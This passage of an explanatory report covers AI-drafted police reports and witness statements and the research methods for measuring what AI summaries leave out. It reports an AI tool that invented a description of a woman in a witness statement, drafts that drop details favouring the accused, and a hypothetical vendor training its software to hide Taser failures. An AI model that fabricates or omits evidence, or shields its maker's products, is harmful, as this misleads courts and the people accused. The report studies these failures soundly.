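Reading the draft may also change what the officer remembers. Stanley argues that officers should give their own account before seeing any footage or draft, because later information can overwrite a memory. The footage and the officer's memory are then two separate pieces of evidence. If the officer starts from a draft based on the footage, the report may become little more than a summary of the recording. He suggests that officers could instead record a spoken account, have software transcribe and tidy it up, and keep the audio.

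Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that a vendor could also train its software to hide problems with its other products or make them look good. Axon's software, for example, could leave out that a Taser failed or hurt someone, a detail that could help the person arrested. Stanley is arguing from incentives and doesn't claim to have caught a company doing this.

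### How much people leave out

Officers left details out of their summaries long before they had AI. In the early 1990s, the British researcher John Baldwin compared police summaries of suspect interviews with the tapes and found many of them inadequate or misleading.

A 2000 study by the psychologist Michael Lamb and colleagues compared audio recordings of 20 interviews with children who might have been abused to the investigators' notes, which were supposed to be verbatim. The notes left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what the interviewers said. The investigators matched fewer than half of the details in their notes with the right kind of question, and they tended to record answers to more pointed questions as answers to open ones.

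The missing questions could matter a lot to the accused, because a child may agree to something untrue if an adult suggests it. The summary of Dana's complaint similarly left out her question about her draft.

An AI tool could do better than these investigators because it has a transcript of both the questions and the answers. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, an analysis of policing in England and Wales, that people also omit things without AI, and that using a tool might make them pay more attention to the risk. An AI summary should therefore be compared with what officers would have written themselves, not with a perfect record.

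### Tests of speed and quality

Early research on Draft One mostly measured whether it saved time. Kulkarni and colleagues report that users claimed to save about 22 minutes per report. But in a year-long randomised trial at a New Hampshire police department, Ian Adams and colleagues at the University of South Carolina found that officers with Draft One wrote reports no faster than those without it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried the tool for three months and decided not to keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025).

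Two later studies, one by Axon's researchers and one by Adams and colleagues, asked people to rate finished reports without telling them which ones involved AI. The ACLU has published a summary of the Adams study.

| | Axon's study | Adams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 24 experts on equity and inclusion in policing | 92 police supervisors |
| Reports | 113 pairs, written with and without AI | 80, of which 20 involved Draft One |
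| Better with AI | Terminology and coherence | No reliable overall improvement |
| Worse with AI | No category | Accuracy |

In the study by Adams and colleagues, using Draft One lowered a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th in supervisors' ratings of how accurate it seemed. The supervisors had approved reports for 22 years on average, but were no better than chance at telling which ones AI had helped write.

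Completeness ratings have the same weakness. In Axon's study, reports written with AI scored 3.83 for completeness and those written without it scored 3.73, a difference that chance could explain. Raters can notice that a report omits the time of an arrest, but they have no reason to look for a suspect's brother if the report never mentions him. The improvement in coherence could also mislead readers, because a smoother report could be more convincing even if it omits evidence against its main account.

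### Checking claims against the footage

A better test compares the model's output with the recording. Mustafa and Husain (2026) did this in November for *From Weapons to Events*, using 27 public body-camera recordings from British police, 118 minutes in total. They tested four systems that listed the events in each recording. Three used general models that take both video and sound, and the fourth was the researchers' own combination of several models. Police have not used any of these systems to list events in recordings.

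A language model checked whether the footage supported each event, and its results matched those of human reviewers for 96 of 100 events. The researchers also measured how many spoken lines each system attributed to the right kind of speaker, such as an officer or a member of the public.

| System | Events the footage did not support | Lines with a wrong or missing speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own system | 13.6% | 27.7% |
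| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% |

The second column includes lines that a system missed, so it partly measures omission. Attributing a line to the wrong person can do even more harm than omitting it, because a suspect could appear to have made someone else's threat. All the systems found events less reliably when the recording was mostly shouting or crowd noise, and arrests in those conditions are perhaps the most likely to lead to disputes about who did what.

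These error rates may not apply to ordinary police work, because the recordings were mostly dramatic incidents published by news outlets. The researchers call the collection a stress test. The results also can't be applied directly to Draft One, which uses only audio and relies on an officer to correct the text. They do show that a model's account can be unreliable even when the model has access to the video.

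The study did not sort the errors by which side they would help. No published study appears to have measured how often AI-drafted police reports leave out evidence that favours the accused, or whether they leave it out more often than other evidence. Police departments are unlikely to find out on their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that more than 18,000 US agencies must each make their own decisions about these tools, without the expertise to assess them. It proposes a federal research programme to help them.

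### Witness statements in England

Hertfordshire police in Britain tested a related tool, ADA, which uses AI to turn an interview with a witness into a written statement. According to Calder and colleagues, one of its statements included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman in the interview.

The invented description is vague enough to sound right. If it matched a suspect, it would make the case against her look stronger, and if it didn't, it could help a guilty person. Calder and colleagues describe how an addition or omission could lead prosecutors to charge someone they would otherwise not have charged, or to drop a charge or choose a lesser one. It could also change a defence lawyer's advice on whether to plead guilty.

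Correcting the statement doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the earlier version still counts as a draft and the defence could use it to suggest that the witness changed her story. An honest witness might then have to explain in court a sentence she never said.

Calder and colleagues also identify several ways in which a tool could remove something important:

- Safety filters might delete swearing, although the exact words may show whether someone committed an offence.
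- The model might flatten a victim's emotional account.
- The statements of several officers might become almost identical.

A model that makes officers' statements more alike could hurt either side. Lawyers for the accused might claim that the officers had colluded. But small differences between officers' accounts can also cut against the main story. If one officer remembers a push and another doesn't, the defence needs to know, and the model could remove that difference.

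The tasks police choose could introduce a slant even if the model has none. Calder and colleagues list 15 tasks that police might give to language models within five years. One is to find passages in different witness statements that support each other. Another is to list what a statement still lacks for proving the offence. None of the 15 is to find where witnesses contradict each other. The list isn't meant to be complete, and a force could ask for contradictions too. If it asks only for supporting passages, though, investigators will get a one-sided selection.

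Errors can also pass from one document to the next. If a witness statement omits a qualification, the police's summary of the case may omit it too. When the defendant pleads guilty, the court may sentence them on the basis of that summary without a trial. In England and Wales, 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea, so most witnesses never get a chance to say in court what their statement left out.

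### Why the first draft matters

Prosecutors in both countries have a duty to share evidence that could help the accused. In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, requires them to give the defence any information they hold that suggests the defendant may be innocent or that could affect the sentence. In England and Wales, the prosecution lists the relevant material that it doesn't plan to rely on, known as *unused material*, and must disclose anything that might reasonably weaken its case or help the defence.

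It is unsettled whether the American duty of disclosure covers an AI draft. Stanley asks whether the prosecution would have to hand over the version the model gave the officer, and warns that failing to do so could lead courts to dismiss charges. Axon's product avoids the question because it doesn't keep the draft. A product manager explained to police customers that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches".

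The draft helps to show who removed a detail. Suppose the siren had been quieter and the transcript had included "My brother lent me the car". If this sentence appeared in the draft but not in the final report, the officer must have taken it out. If it appeared in neither, the model left it out and the officer didn't restore it. Without the draft, nobody can tell these cases apart. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told KQED that an officer caught in a lie could blame the AI.

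An Axon executive has replied that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version of a report. EFF considers this a poor comparison, because those versions all come from one person, while a Draft One report combines text from Axon's software with the officer's edits. EFF seems right, because the software's draft is an account of the recording that the officer chose to change, which reveals more than an officer's own unfinished sentences would.

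The stronger reply from police is that the recording still exists. Ian White, a police captain in Campbell, California, calls the video the "gold standard" and expects it to settle any mistake. The video can also show what the model left out, but someone has to watch it. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, report that public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have had up to 525 minor cases each in Utah and as many as 1,000 clients in parts of Louisiana. The 17 defence professionals they interviewed thought AI would be most useful for going through large amounts of evidence. A defender might then use an AI summary of the footage to check an AI report of it, and both could miss the same detail.

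Keeping every draft also made more work for police and prosecutors in the Hertfordshire trial, because police had to disclose all versions of each transcript and statement. Courts there already have a record backlog.

### New laws and two Arizona cases

As a bill, California's SB 524 required police to disclose their use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final version. EFF wrote at the time that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. The law professor Andrew Ferguson has since said that other states should follow California's and Utah's laws. The Utah bill that EFF described required disclosure of AI use.

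A disclosure that a report was written with AI reveals less than a saved draft, but it lets people find the report. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure at the end of each such report, and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months by searching for the product's name. Anyone comparing the reports with recordings would need such a list.

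The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced in September 2024 that it would not accept police reports written with AI. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes the office as the first in the country to do so publicly. According to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026), the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, urged caution in September 2026 as more departments in the state began using the tools.

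In November, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man whom a state trooper had arrested for drunk driving. The trooper had noted at the end of his report that he had used Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, to help write it. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) reports that Fenzel could not tell whether AI had written some or all of the allegations, so he could not decide whether there was probable cause, the minimum evidence needed to hold someone. The case can still go ahead.

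*Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the note had also stated that all the facts came from the officer, which evidently did not satisfy Fenzel. A representative of the trooper's department replied that troopers must check each draft against the footage and other evidence, and that a supervisor also reviews it. The policy may be sound, but the note gave Fenzel no way to know whether the trooper had followed it.

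County prosecutors have since suggested longer disclosure wording, quoted in The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). In substance, it describes AI as "solely an administrative writing aid" used for grammar, organisation and clarity, and attributes all the facts to the officer's own investigation. An officer who used AI only to tidy a finished report could honestly sign this, but it fits Draft One badly because that software selects facts from a transcript before the officer has written anything.

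Fenzel's second case involved Draft One. Police in the town of Gilbert had arrested a woman after relatives alleged that she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. The most serious charge was aggravated assault. But the report also recorded that she had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim. Fenzel found probable cause for two lesser charges but not for the assault charge.

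The report in this case kept two details that cut against the main story, and the assault charge failed at its first hearing. Without them, the report would still have described a woman holding a knife to someone's face. The officer's disclosure does not show whether the model's draft included the two details or the officer added them later.

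## Measuring what a summary leaves out

Researchers have measured omission most carefully in medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. A hospital can't pay a doctor to compare every note with its recording, so the usual check is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. In August, Fox and colleagues tested whether these judges notice omissions.

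In a consultation, unlike a dispute, the doctor and the patient want the same thing, and no fact in the note shows that either of them is at fault. The methods can still be adapted to disputes.

### Removing a fact on purpose

To test a judge, researchers need notes that they know to be incomplete and notes that they know to be complete. Notes written by doctors turned out to be unsuitable as the complete ones. A model compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact. Fox and colleagues therefore built their own pairs. They made most of the pairs that test omissions in five steps:

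1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls check the list. In a test on 27 consultations that the researchers had written themselves, this step recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the authors' own lists.
2. A model corrects the doctor's note against the list, which gives the clean note.
3. A model finds every place where the clean note states the chosen fact. About a third of the facts appeared more than once.
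4. The researchers' software deletes the fact, either everywhere or only from its main place.
5. Two models from different families check that the deletion worked, that no other fact went with it, and that the note still reads naturally.

The last step rejected 55 of the 126 attempts to remove a fact completely. Just over half of the rejections were because a trace of the fact remained. Anyone who builds a similar test from disputes will probably have the same problem, because people in a dispute keep quoting one another.

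The finished set has 500 pairs. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 of them and contains an added or altered statement in the other 202.

### What the judges caught

Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, made by combining three choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked it once or eight times.

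The main measure was the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

Those scores overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has only one version of each note. When the judges saw single notes, the design that caught the largest share of incomplete notes flagged 42% of them, but it also flagged 32% of the complete ones.

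Omissions are harder for a judge to catch than additions, because the judge can look up an added statement in the transcript. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a much simpler task. It showed 14 models a poem, a list of numbers or a change to computer code, next to a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best model's average score was 71%, on a measure that penalises both misses and false reports. Three of the models scored nearly 99.5% when asked to find lines inserted into poems instead.

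Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deleted lines because the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, has nothing to relate to where a line is gone. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance by 35.7% on average. An LLM judge can't use that fix, because whoever inserted the placeholders would already have to know what was missing.

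The models tested in *AbsenceBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. An ordinary file-comparison program could solve the task, but it wouldn't work on a summary, because a summary changes almost every line.

Doctors seem to miss omissions and errors more evenly than machine judges do. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, about the same share as of the planted errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only indicative, but it suggests that the imbalance comes from the machine judges rather than from reviewing itself.

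A model can also appear to find omissions because it always suggests adding something. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models as reviewers of lists of acceptable answers. When two correct answers were missing, small models recovered them only 10 to 15% of the time, although they proposed about one addition per list even when nothing was missing. A stronger model looked much better until the researchers subtracted its false alarms:

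*adjusted detection = share of real omissions found − share of complete lists that drew the same suggestion*

After this correction, its detection of omissions was indistinguishable from zero in one test and below zero in the other. Any tool for finding omissions in dispute summaries therefore needs to be tested on complete summaries too. The judge that flagged 42% of incomplete notes also flagged 32% of complete ones, and the ten-point difference could be chance once repeated runs on the same note are counted as one.

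### Checking one fact at a time

Rewording the prompt, asking for more votes and having software optimise the instructions all failed to produce a usable judge. Detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller ones. In their pipeline, a model lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades the importance of the rest, and a third checks whether each fact appears in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

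They also tested a single prompt that tells the model to make the list and then check it, with room to reason before answering.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete notes flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The single prompt catches more omissions, but a reviewer who receives only a score has to reread the whole transcript to find them. A note that the summary omits the question before "you're finished" would be far more useful to Dana's manager than a score of 9 out of 10.

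When the researchers gave the list to an ordinary judge but still asked for one overall score, they got about a third of the improvement. The rest came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact.

Averaging those verdicts discarded much of their information. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and incomplete notes 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. In one part of the data, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of incomplete notes, while the average caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms. A dispute summary that left out only D4 would also have a high average.

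Both methods miss most deletions when the note repeats the fact elsewhere. In 57 pairs, the researchers had deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement. The pipeline caught none of these and the single prompt caught four. Such deletions can still matter, even if the note is arguably complete, because the restatement was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor who checks only the expected section would miss it.

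The single prompt also had more trouble with partial omissions, catching 28% of the notes that kept a fragment of a fact, compared with 53% of those that had lost the fact completely. A softened detail is similar to such a fragment, so a detector would probably miss the change to Dana's joke, which was reduced to "tension on both sides", more often than the loss of Sam's recollection.

The rates also changed on notes from commercial scribes, where the pipeline flagged 52% of notes with a verified omission and 22% of notes in which an earlier check had found nothing wrong. Real notes have many omissions, so a threshold that works on notes with a single planted omission flags too many of them.

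The pipeline works much like the procedure that built the test, so the test may favour it. Fox and colleagues reply that a separately written fact-by-fact method ranked the pairs about as well, and that a physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed. However, the physician was a co-author, and the team builds evaluation tools commercially. Listing facts did little to catch invented ones, so a fact-by-fact check should supplement, not replace, a check for false statements.

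### Changing the source instead

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions without searching the summary at all. Their sources are meeting transcripts, which are closer to a workplace quarrel than a consultation is. A language model computes how probable the summary is, given the transcript. The researchers then replace one fact in the transcript with a plausible alternative and have the model compute the probability again:

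*dependence = log-probability of the summary given the original − log-probability given the altered version*

Both terms are per-token averages. Altering the source should make the summary less probable if the summary states the fact, but should barely change its probability if the summary omits the fact.

The team tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without. In 48 of the pairs, the fact was a qualification or the reason for a decision, which are details that often matter in a dispute. Depending on the model, the method ranked a summary with an omission above one without it 76 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method that used only the text reached 64%. When the researchers altered facts unrelated to the one under test, the result fell to about 54%.

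The method partly responds to wording, though. After the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning, the figure dropped to between 59 and 62%. Somebody also has to name the fact first, so people can use the method to confirm a suspicion about Sam's recollection but not to find a problem they didn't already suspect.

### Learning importance from past summaries

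All these methods need a way to identify which facts are worth keeping. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) bases this on what doctors included in past summaries. For 5,000 hospital admissions, a model marked which sentences in each record the doctor's summary covered. A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences doctors would cover. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks the sentences in the record, and a language model flags any of the top 100 that the AI summary doesn't cover as possible omissions.

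Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 patients. Of these, 56% were meaningful according to at least one clinician, compared with 33% for a system in which a language model judged importance by itself. Learning from past summaries evidently works better than asking a model what matters, at least in the one hospital studied.

A detector trained on past summaries would also learn any habit that their writers shared. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' summaries may leave out important information and that these omissions carry over into their labels. One doctor's lapses probably do little harm, because they average out over thousands of records, but a habit common to most of the writers would remain in the labels.

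Suppose a company trained such a detector on ten years of managers' notes about complaints. If the managers seldom mentioned what bystanders said, the detector would rank Sam's message low. The message might then never reach the second step, and the tool would report that nothing was missing. That would be worse than having no tool, because it would give Dana's manager a reason to trust the summary. The police summaries that John Baldwin found inadequate would be equally bad training material.

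Summaries that both parties had corrected would be a better source. The developers could also test the detector directly by placing the same message in two chats that favour opposite sides and comparing how highly the detector ranks it in each.

### Scoring the summary of Dana's complaint

The measure below is a proposal assembled from these methods, and nobody has tested it on real disputes. It has four steps:

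1. List the details in the source that bear on the dispute, without looking at the summary.
2. Label each one as supporting or disconfirming and give it a weight for importance, still without looking at the summary.
3. Check each detail against the summary separately. A kept detail earns 1, a softened one 0.5, and an omitted or reframed one 0.
4. Calculate retention for each side, and subtract.

*retention = sum of (weight × credit) ÷ sum of weights*

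*retention gap = retention of supporting details − retention of disconfirming details*

If every detail has the same weight, the summary of Dana's complaint scores 0.83 for retention of supporting details, because it keeps 5 of the 6. Of the four disconfirming details, it keeps Lee's apology and softens Dana's joke, which gets half credit, so the score is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375. The gap is 0.46, or 0.58 if the joke gets no credit.

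If all details have equal weight, an apology counts as much as the question that shows an apparent threat was a remark about a draft. The weights in this table are more realistic, though still a matter of judgment.

| Disconfirming detail | Credit | Weight | Credit × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: Lee apologises | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D2: Dana mocks Lee first | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| D3: Sam remembers that both interrupted | 0 | 2 | 0 |
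| D4: "You're finished" answers a question about a draft | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 2.5 |

Disconfirming retention falls to 2.5 ÷ 9 = 0.28. For a fair comparison, the supporting details need weights on the same scale. If the two unanswered questions in C6 together count 1 and the other five details count 2 each, supporting retention is 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 and the gap grows to 0.63.

The third step also needs a rule for details that contradict each other. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) counts a conflict between news reports as kept only if the summary gives both versions and attributes each to a report that contains it. By this standard, ordinary AI summaries of 245 news stories kept 18% of the conflicts, while a system that extracted and labelled the claims before writing kept 61%. The summary of Dana's complaint would fail the same test for Monday's meeting because it correctly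 attributes one version to Dana but doesn't give Sam's.

A simple count handles details that depend on each other badly. The summary gets full credit for quoting "you're finished" (C2), although the quotation is misleading without D4. Removing that credit would lower supporting retention to 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 and shrink the equal-weight gap to 0.29, so the misleading quotation would make the summary look fairer. It is better to leave the score unchanged and list next to it any pair where the summary keeps one detail but omits the other detail needed to understand it.

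A list of facts could also omit D4 from the start. "Dana asks whether her draft needs more work" looks trivial by itself, so a model grading facts one at a time would probably give it a low weight. The instructions for the first step should therefore require noting what each quoted message was replying to.

### Why a gap does not prove bias

One summary contains too few details to prove much. The summary of Dana's complaint dropped or weakened four of the ten details, and three of those four helped Lee. If the model had picked the four at random, there would have been about a 12% chance that at least three helped Lee.

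More summaries would remove that doubt, but a more serious one is that the disconfirming details may be harder to summarise. A model that lost them for that reason would produce a gap in Dana's chat even if it had no bias toward the main story.

The role-swap test separates these explanations by keeping the detail fixed and changing the story around it. For example, two versions of a chat contain the same joke by Dana about Lee's last presentation, in the same words and the same place. In one version, most of the other messages show Lee bullying Dana, so the joke cuts against the main story. In the other, most of them show Dana bullying Lee, so the joke supports it. A model summarises each version many times.

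*role-swap effect = retention when the detail supports the main story − retention when it cuts against it*

If the joke appears in 80% of the summaries when it supports the story and in 50% when it cuts against it, the effect is 30 percentage points. The next table shows why the ordinary gap can't measure this effect. In it, two invented models summarise a chat in which a plain detail supports the main story and a hedged one cuts against it.

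| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain detail survives when it supports / cuts against the story | 80% / 80% | 80% / 50% |
| Hedged detail survives when it supports / cuts against the story | 50% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| Retention gap in this chat | 30 points | 30 points |
| Role-swap effect | 0 points | 30 points |

Model A omits hedged details regardless of which side they help, so telling it to preserve qualifications might be enough to fix the problem. The same instruction would probably help less with Model B, which omits any details that don't fit the main story.

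The margin of error depends on the number of summaries. With 100 summaries of each version, a measured effect of 30 points has a margin of about 12 points either way. With only 20 of each, the margin is about 28 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Even a thousand summaries of one chat would show only how the model treats that chat, so a real test would need many disputes.

Some details cut against the main story whether Lee or Dana is the bully. Sam's statement that both of them interrupted, for example, supports only a story in which they share the blame, so that would have to be the main story in the second version of the chat.

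### What to hold constant

A role-swap test is only as good as its control of everything else that could affect whether a detail survives.

| Feature | How to control it |
|---|---|
| Position | Put the detail in the same place in both versions, then repeat the test with it at the start, middle and end |
| Length | Use identical wording for the detail, and set the same length for every summary |
| Repetition | State the detail once in both versions, then test separately what happens when someone repeats it |
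| Importance | Have people grade the detail in both versions before anyone sees a summary |

Controlling statistically for position, length and repetition, without a swap, would not be enough. Lin and colleagues tried to predict which sentences doctors would cover from each of these features alone, and each did little better than chance. Predictions based on the words in a sentence did much better. The swap controls for wording because the detail has the same words in both versions.

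A role swap changes the rest of the chat, and any change to a source can alter a model's output. *Compared to What?* (2026) shows this with medical questions. Swapping a patient's gender changed the models' answers, but harmless rewording changed them almost as often. A role-swap test therefore needs a third version of the chat, reworded without changing who is to blame. If the share of summaries that keep the joke differs by 25 points between two versions that tell the same story, a 30-point difference after a role swap is very weak evidence that the roles matter.

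Importance is the hardest feature to control because swapping the roles can change it. When most of the chat shows Dana bullying Lee, her joke is one more example of something the reader already knows. If Lee does most of the bullying instead, the joke may be the only sign that Dana started the quarrel, and a careful human writer might keep it more often. A role-swap effect of zero would then mean that the model keeps the joke equally often in both chats, even though it matters more in the second.

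### Who decides what counts

These scores all depend on how someone labels the details. Lee's apology counts as disconfirming in the table above, but another reader could take it as an admission of guilt. If it were relabeled as supporting, supporting retention with equal weights would be 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86, disconfirming retention would be 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.17, and the gap would rise from 0.46 to 0.69 with no change to the summary.

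Medical research shows how much graders can disagree even when they judge only importance. Fox and colleagues had two language models grade how much it would matter if a note got each of 171 details wrong. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreement was also lopsided, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other put in the middle grade.

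The researchers then wrote a rubric with definitions, examples and a fixed order of questions, starting with whether the next clinician would plausibly act differently because of the error. With the rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.66. These were a different pair of models grading a different set of details, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rubric. In a comparison closer to the original one, agreement with the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

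People can apply the rubric too. Two clinicians who graded separate sets of findings matched its grades in 25 of 32 cases and were one grade off in the other seven.

Without such a rubric, experts often agree only modestly about omissions. The two clinicians reached a kappa of 0.43 when reviewing the candidates from *OmitEHR* and 0.18 when reviewing those from the rival system. The two legal experts whose ratings Elaraby and Litman used reached 0.46 before the researchers removed the summaries on which the experts differed most.

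A rubric for disputes could begin with a similar test: would a fair-minded manager plausibly reach a different finding, or question a different person, if this detail were missing? D4 clearly passes, but the unanswered questions in C6 probably don't.

However, graders can agree and still be wrong. Two graders who both accept the story of a bully may agree that Sam's recollection is unimportant. The medical graders also didn't have to decide which side a fact helped, which may be harder to agree on than how important it is.

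As a precaution, each party could nominate details before the grading starts. The graders would then confirm that each detail is in the source and apply the rubric without knowing who nominated it. Trivial details would get low weights, so a party would gain little by flooding the list with them. Where the graders still disagree, the result should be a range, such as a gap of 0.46 to 0.69, because a single figure would hide the disagreement.

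### Whether readers reach the same judgment

Researchers can run a reader test without these labels. They randomly assign people to read either the full chat or the summary, then ask how much each person in the dispute was to blame, how sure they are, and what they would want to check. If the two groups give similar answers, the omissions may not matter much, even if the retention gap is large.

A third group should read the summary with D2, D3 and D4 restored. Suppose readers of the chat put Lee's share of the blame at 50% on average, readers of the summary at 80%, and readers of the restored version at 55%. Most of the shift would then come from omitting those three details, not from shortening the chat as such.

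The test can show that a summary changes people's judgment, but not which judgment is fair. People who read the full chat may also settle on one story, as the students in Simon and colleagues' libel experiment did, so their judgment can't be treated as the correct answer.

Names and roles could also influence readers. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) describes a way to control for this. Models summarised identical texts, each with balanced good and bad points, about people from different demographic groups. A script then masked the words that revealed the group, and the researchers repeated a decision task using the masked summaries. Any consistent difference between groups had to come from what the summaries included or how they phrased it. Replacing "Dana" and "Lee" with "Colleague A" and "Colleague B" would similarly mask names and roles in dispute summaries.

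A language model can act as the reader, which costs less than using people and avoids fatigue. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tried this with assistants whose replies could lose important information because of a stored preference. GPT-6 Luna played a user without expert knowledge, read a reply and wrote a plan for what to do next. In the baseline condition, 20% of its plans were harmful or uninformed. In the other conditions the share was between 20 and 23%, and only one of the increases was statistically reliable.

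That result doesn't show that omissions are harmless. The reader filled gaps from its own knowledge, and it became less confident when a reply was only a few words long. The summary of Dana's complaint reads as if it were complete, so a reader has no such cue that something is missing. A reader can use general knowledge to fill in standard safety advice that a reply left out, but not to work out what Sam saw in Monday's meeting.
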